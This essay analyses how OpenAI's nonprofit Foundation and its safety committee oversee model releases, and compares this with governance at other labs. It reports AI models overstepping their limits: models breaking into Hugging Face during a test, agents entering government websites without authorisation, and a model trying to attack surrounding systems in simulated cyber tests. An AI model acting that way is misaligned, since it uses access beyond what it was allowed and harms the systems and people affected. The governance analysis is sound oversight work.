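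Google merged its labs seven months before OpenAI's board changed, so it cannot have been reacting to the new directors. It was probably reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched under the old board. Anthropic's faster releases came later and could be partly a response to OpenAI's conduct under its new board. The comparison is therefore good evidence that labs can become more commercial without a board crisis, but OpenAI's crisis could still have made the whole industry move somewhat faster.

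### Founders or a nonprofit as guardians

Anthropic's founders told investors in the filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", the Straits Times reported. On this view, people who believe in the mission and cannot be outvoted by shareholders will protect it better than outside directors. They also have inside knowledge of the company and the loyalty of its staff, which OpenAI's old board lacked in November 2023.

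What happened at the other labs suggests that founders need votes as well as conviction to protect a mission. DeepMind's founders kept running their lab after the sale, but they could not make Google grant them independence. Musk had the votes at xAI and used his control to give up its public benefit duty. These cases don't prove that Anthropic's founders will do the same, especially since seven people share their power and a trust chooses most of the board. But under founder control, the mission depends on what the founders currently believe, which can change. Amodei and his colleagues made the pledge to pause in 2023, dropped it in February 2026 and paused releases anyway in November.

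Nonprofit control has not made OpenAI's conduct clearly different from that of the other labs. OpenAI also loosened its rules and later paused risky work. The advantage is that the nonprofit's board can remove the chief executive, at least in law. Anthropic's trust offers a similar check, but nobody outside the company has seen it oppose the founders. Fried and his co-author found that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both helped build the case against Altman, gave no comparable body power over the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

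Founder control at Anthropic will also end. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left, and directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. The trust's four directors will have to defend the mission without the founders' votes, and public shareholders will have much more say over the other three seats.

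## What OpenAI's nonprofit board can now stop, and whether it has

For now, Anthropic's trust can rely on founders who hold most of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation has its own special class of shares, on terms OpenAI agreed to with two states in October 2025. Its directors have the legal power to stop a dangerous model, but it is much harder to find out whether they have ever used that power.

### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

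Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring for just over a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings could intervene because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity. Bonta signed a more detailed memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October, the day before the recapitalisation closed (California Attorney General, 2025).

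The Foundation's 26% stake gives it wealth, but its control comes from separate Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the company's board.

| Decision | What the Foundation can do | Limit |
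|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the company's board | Appoint the directors and remove them | Lasts only while it holds the Class N shares |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | Refuse written approval | Same |
| Creating new shares that can vote on directors | Refuse written approval | Same, with an exception for some Class B shares |
| Releasing a model | Demand safeguards or halt the release, through its Safety and Security Committee | The committee has to know about the problem |
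| Using the company's staff, models and research | Demand what it reasonably needs, free of charge | Only to support its mission |

The Foundation's directors may give up the Class N shares. They must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. That gives him time to investigate or go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. So the arrangement protects the Foundation's control far better against investors and managers than against the Foundation's own directors.

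On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing duty. But it can be hard to tell which questions are about safety, and Bracy noted that the company's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. If the directors are choosing between a November and a January launch for a model, for example, they can consider the revenue from Christmas subscriptions only if they treat the choice as a product question rather than a safety question.

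The committee had the power to halt a release before the recapitalisation. OpenAI set up an earlier version in 2024, with Altman as a member, that could only make recommendations. That September the company made the committee independent, removed Altman and gave it the power to delay a launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers it already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

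The directors who took over after November 2023 created a formal check on releases and kept it when the company restructured. This counts against the idea that the new board only loosened controls, although OpenAI was then facing public criticism over its safety teams and may have acted partly for that reason. The states mainly made the check harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

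### How a release decision reaches the committee

Staff test a model and report to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. Altman or his designate then makes the decision. The nonprofit board's safety committee can stop a launch even if the model meets all of the company's risk thresholds.

It is less clear whether a launch has to wait for the committee. Under the memorandum, the company and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice", which suggests that nothing is released until the committee agrees. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, likewise gives the committee the final say on releases. Stokel-Walker, however, writes that management decides and the committee can intervene, which is closer to a veto.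 The contract should settle this. OpenAI must give California a copy, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish one.

The difference between requiring the committee's approval and giving it only a veto would matter most when people inside the company disagree. Suppose the advisory group wants another month of tests, and Altman overrules it on a Friday with the launch planned for Tuesday. If the company needs approval, the launch waits until the committee has met. If the committee has only a veto, it has four days to hear about the disagreement, understand it and act.

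Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also gets whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. The old board's outside directors had no such right, or at least none that worked. But how much Kolter learns this way depends on what management tells the directors. If the directors don't hear about an argument over testing, he may not either.

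The Foundation could use its right to the company's staff and models to check management's account of the risks. If the two sides can't agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore borrow some of the company's researchers, or hire its own testers and give them access to an unreleased model. A committee with its own test results would depend much less on what management tells it. Nothing in the memorandum obliges the Foundation to do this, so the value of this right depends on how demanding the directors are.

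The committee's power over training is also less explicit than its power over releases. It oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, and it can demand "mitigation measures", but the only drastic measure either state named is halting a release. Models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee could reasonably argue that stopping a dangerous training run is a mitigation measure, but management could answer that the wording lets the committee stop only releases.

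### The directors who would have to say no

The day after the restructuring, the critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooked Altman's dismissal in 2023, which was a clear attempt to use the nonprofit's authority. But that attempt failed within days, so it better supports a narrower criticism, that legal control is worth little if the directors cannot or will not use it.

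Many of the Foundation's directors, including appointees Vélez and Vince, also sit on the company's board. A four-member Foundation committee judges whether a launch endangers the mission, and in November 2025 every member except Kolter held seats on both boards. As company directors, those three also approve budgets and sales targets that may depend on the launch. The memorandum requires annual training to remind them that their duties are to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

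The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a conflict even for directors who own no shares. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI raised money in early November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its stake would have been worth $325 billion. A decision that cut the valuation by 10% would have cost it $32.5 billion, more than the $25 billion it initially committed to health and AI resilience. A conscientious director might hesitate to give up that much charitable spending to avoid a danger that may never occur.

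The Foundation could reduce this conflict by gradually selling its stake and investing the money elsewhere. It would then have much less to lose from halting a release, and it would still appoint the directors even without the stake. Bracy presented this possibility as a risk investors ought to know about, but it would be an advantage for someone who cares more about the mission.

Selling the stake would not remove OpenAI's other commitments. As part of the recapitalisation, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI would still have to pay for computing power if a committee delayed a model. It also warned prospective investors that its results could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, though OpenAI described this as a standard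 disclosure.

Defenders of the structure can point out that it gives directors a milder option than the one they used in 2023. Dismissing a chief executive puts jobs and shares at risk, so staff and investors have strong reasons to fight it. Delaying one model by a month threatens far less, and few employees would leave over it. The committee might therefore be able to use its power when removing Altman would be excessive or impossible.

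They can also point to Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, which gave the committee a second member without a vote on the company's board. Assuming nobody left, three of the committee's five members were then directors on both boards, compared with three of four before. Those three still had a majority, but Kolter and Christiano needed to persuade only one of them.

Christiano would be an unusual choice for a company that wanted a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He listed slowing development among the steps companies could take on their own.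 The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

Delaware and California had given OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment, seven weeks before the deadline, satisfies Delaware's requirement. California's requires "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on that board. Christiano was not a director when the state signed the memorandum, so on a strict reading, someone already on both boards had to give up their seat on the company's board. California may well accept a looser reading, since Christiano brings the independence the rule was meant to secure.

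The structure's main weakness is that it depends so heavily on appointments like this one. OpenAI has to tell California before it changes the committee's authority, but not before it changes the members. A future board could therefore appoint less demanding people without changing the committee's formal powers. Delaware is entitled to notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but that might not cover the appointment of a new committee member.

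### The pauses and launches of 2026

OpenAI slowed down or restricted its most advanced models four times between August and the end of September 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who explained it publicly | Events just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced on 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki | The Hugging Face breach and a warning about Astra's cyber capability |
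| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra with restricted access to its advanced cyber capabilities | The company and Altman | Astra's Critical rating and a voluntary federal review |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models | The company | Disclosure that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Researchers' concerns about the model |

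The August pause began after an accident, the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. After its 7 August warning about Astra, OpenAI also paused activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

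Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is partly fair, because Astra had not been involved in the breach and would have needed stronger safeguards anyway. But OpenAI also named the breach as one of two developments that made the work more urgent, and without it the company might have waited longer to make such disruptive changes.

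Altman presented the slowdown as the company keeping its promise. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its September account of Astra mentioned a decision by the board or the committee. The public evidence therefore suggests that management chose to pause under pressure from the incident, although the committee could have asked for the pause in private.

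OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, but Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued. So management was willing to delay future models, which is a real disadvantage in a race with Anthropic, but the pause is little evidence of whether it would have given up current revenue.

The main safety decision in launching GPT-6 Astra was how much of the model's capability to release. In September, OpenAI let a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work and planned to give wider access to people defending computer systems. It warned that safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which is a drawback for paying customers. It also reported that Astra behaved better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated cyber tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems, without the usual safeguards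 blocking anything, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

This was probably the most important release the committee had yet considered, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The committee either approved the launch or chose not to stop it, so it shares responsibility for the release even if management designed the restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the federal government also reviewed the model, but that the review was voluntary and the government has not published how such reviews work. Officials may have influenced the restrictions, but nothing suggests that they imposed them.

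Less than four weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had evidently decided that the August measures were not enough. By then Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also called for a slower pace and Altman had agreed, so Altman would have lost credibility by carrying on as before.

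OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety staff can affect a launch. Beaumont reported that the company did so because its own researchers had raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship product.

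But the withdrawal also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as companies faced pressure to answer for misuse of their models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week and promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Fifty days later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. With these other models to sell, withdrawing one cost OpenAI much less than withdrawing its only new model of the year would have.

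These decisions show that OpenAI sometimes chooses safety over speed. But they don't show that the nonprofit's board was the reason, because each followed a serious incident or an alarming test result. Anthropic, which has a different structure, paused some work after similar accidents. Christiano's appointment cannot explain the August pause or the restrictions on Astra, since both came before he joined. He had been a director for less than three weeks when OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, and he has no publicly reported role in that decision.

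### Why a committee that never halts anything could still matter

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He had also not commented publicly on the 2026 incidents by the time Christiano joined. If the committee has never halted anything, it could be weak, or management could be fixing problems early to avoid a halt.

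Outsiders could see no halts whether the committee is strict or passive. Suppose that delaying a model voluntarily costs OpenAI $1 billion, while a halt by the committee after the company has prepared the launch costs $4 billion. A management that cared only about money would delay voluntarily if it thought the chance of a halt was above 25%, because a 25% chance of losing $4 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion. With a strict committee, management would always delay first, so the committee would never have to act. Management would launch if the committee were passive, and the committee would let it.

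The two cases differ in how many risky models reach the public, which is hard to observe. It would help to know how often management has overruled the advisory group and what the committee did next. The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Without revealing anything about the models, it could include how many times the committee asked for changes. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

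Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the company deserves some credit for the withdrawn model and the restricted launch, since outsiders could observe both. Outsiders cannot credit or blame the committee on the same basis, because its behaviour remains private. Even a director who successfully pushed for a delay would have no obvious way to prove it without breaking confidentiality.

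### Dismissals, the listing and a state investigation

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded the mandates of their jobs. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

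The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and the three had an interest in defending their conduct. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, the committee would be weaker even though its legal powers had not changed. Its part-time directors depend on researchers to tell them when something is wrong, and they cannot halt a model over a problem that everyone is afraid to report. Researchers' concerns had led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks earlier.

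The three asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and to explain clearly how staff may work with other organisations. The committee oversees safety practices across the company, so it could reasonably take up all three requests. Its response would be a better test of its independence than another pause that management also wanted.

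Korbak and colleagues also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing the frontier, meaning slower development of the most advanced models. In 2023 almost all the staff had defeated the nonprofit's directors by threatening to leave, but by 2026 a committee that delayed a model could expect support from at least some employees. Pressure from employees may also have contributed to the autumn's caution, alongside management's own judgment.

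OpenAI plans to list its shares, which will put more outside money at stake in its next difficult decision. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) dated the confidential filing to 8 June, while SmartAsset gave 22 May. In July, Asianet Newsable said a listing could still come before the end of the year. Altman ruled that out in September, and SmartAsset reported that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on safety first.

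If OpenAI postponed its listing mainly for safety, the delay was a further sign of restraint, since the company burns so much cash. But OpenAI had said in June that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, so it had never been committed to a quick listing. Investors may also have been less eager than it hoped. The November funding valued it at $1.25 trillion, less than the roughly $1.4 trillion it had reportedly sought, though that valuation came after Altman's announcement.

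A listing would not by itself let the public choose OpenAI's directors. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares and could refuse most new classes of shares that vote on board seats. Public investors could still affect decisions through the share price. If a release were halted, the price would reflect within minutes how much investors thought the halt had cost. OpenAI must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The prospectus should explain the Foundation's control in more detail, because a committee that can stop the company's main product is a significant risk to anyone buying shares.

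Bracy's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the federal securities regulator to pause or put conditions on the listing until OpenAI fully discloses such risks. She and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, also reported in July that California's attorney general, replying to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation covers, so it isn't evidence that the company has broken the 2025 agreement. If the state finds a breach, it can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives employees and the public no such right, so enforcement is largely left to the two attorneys general and their successors.
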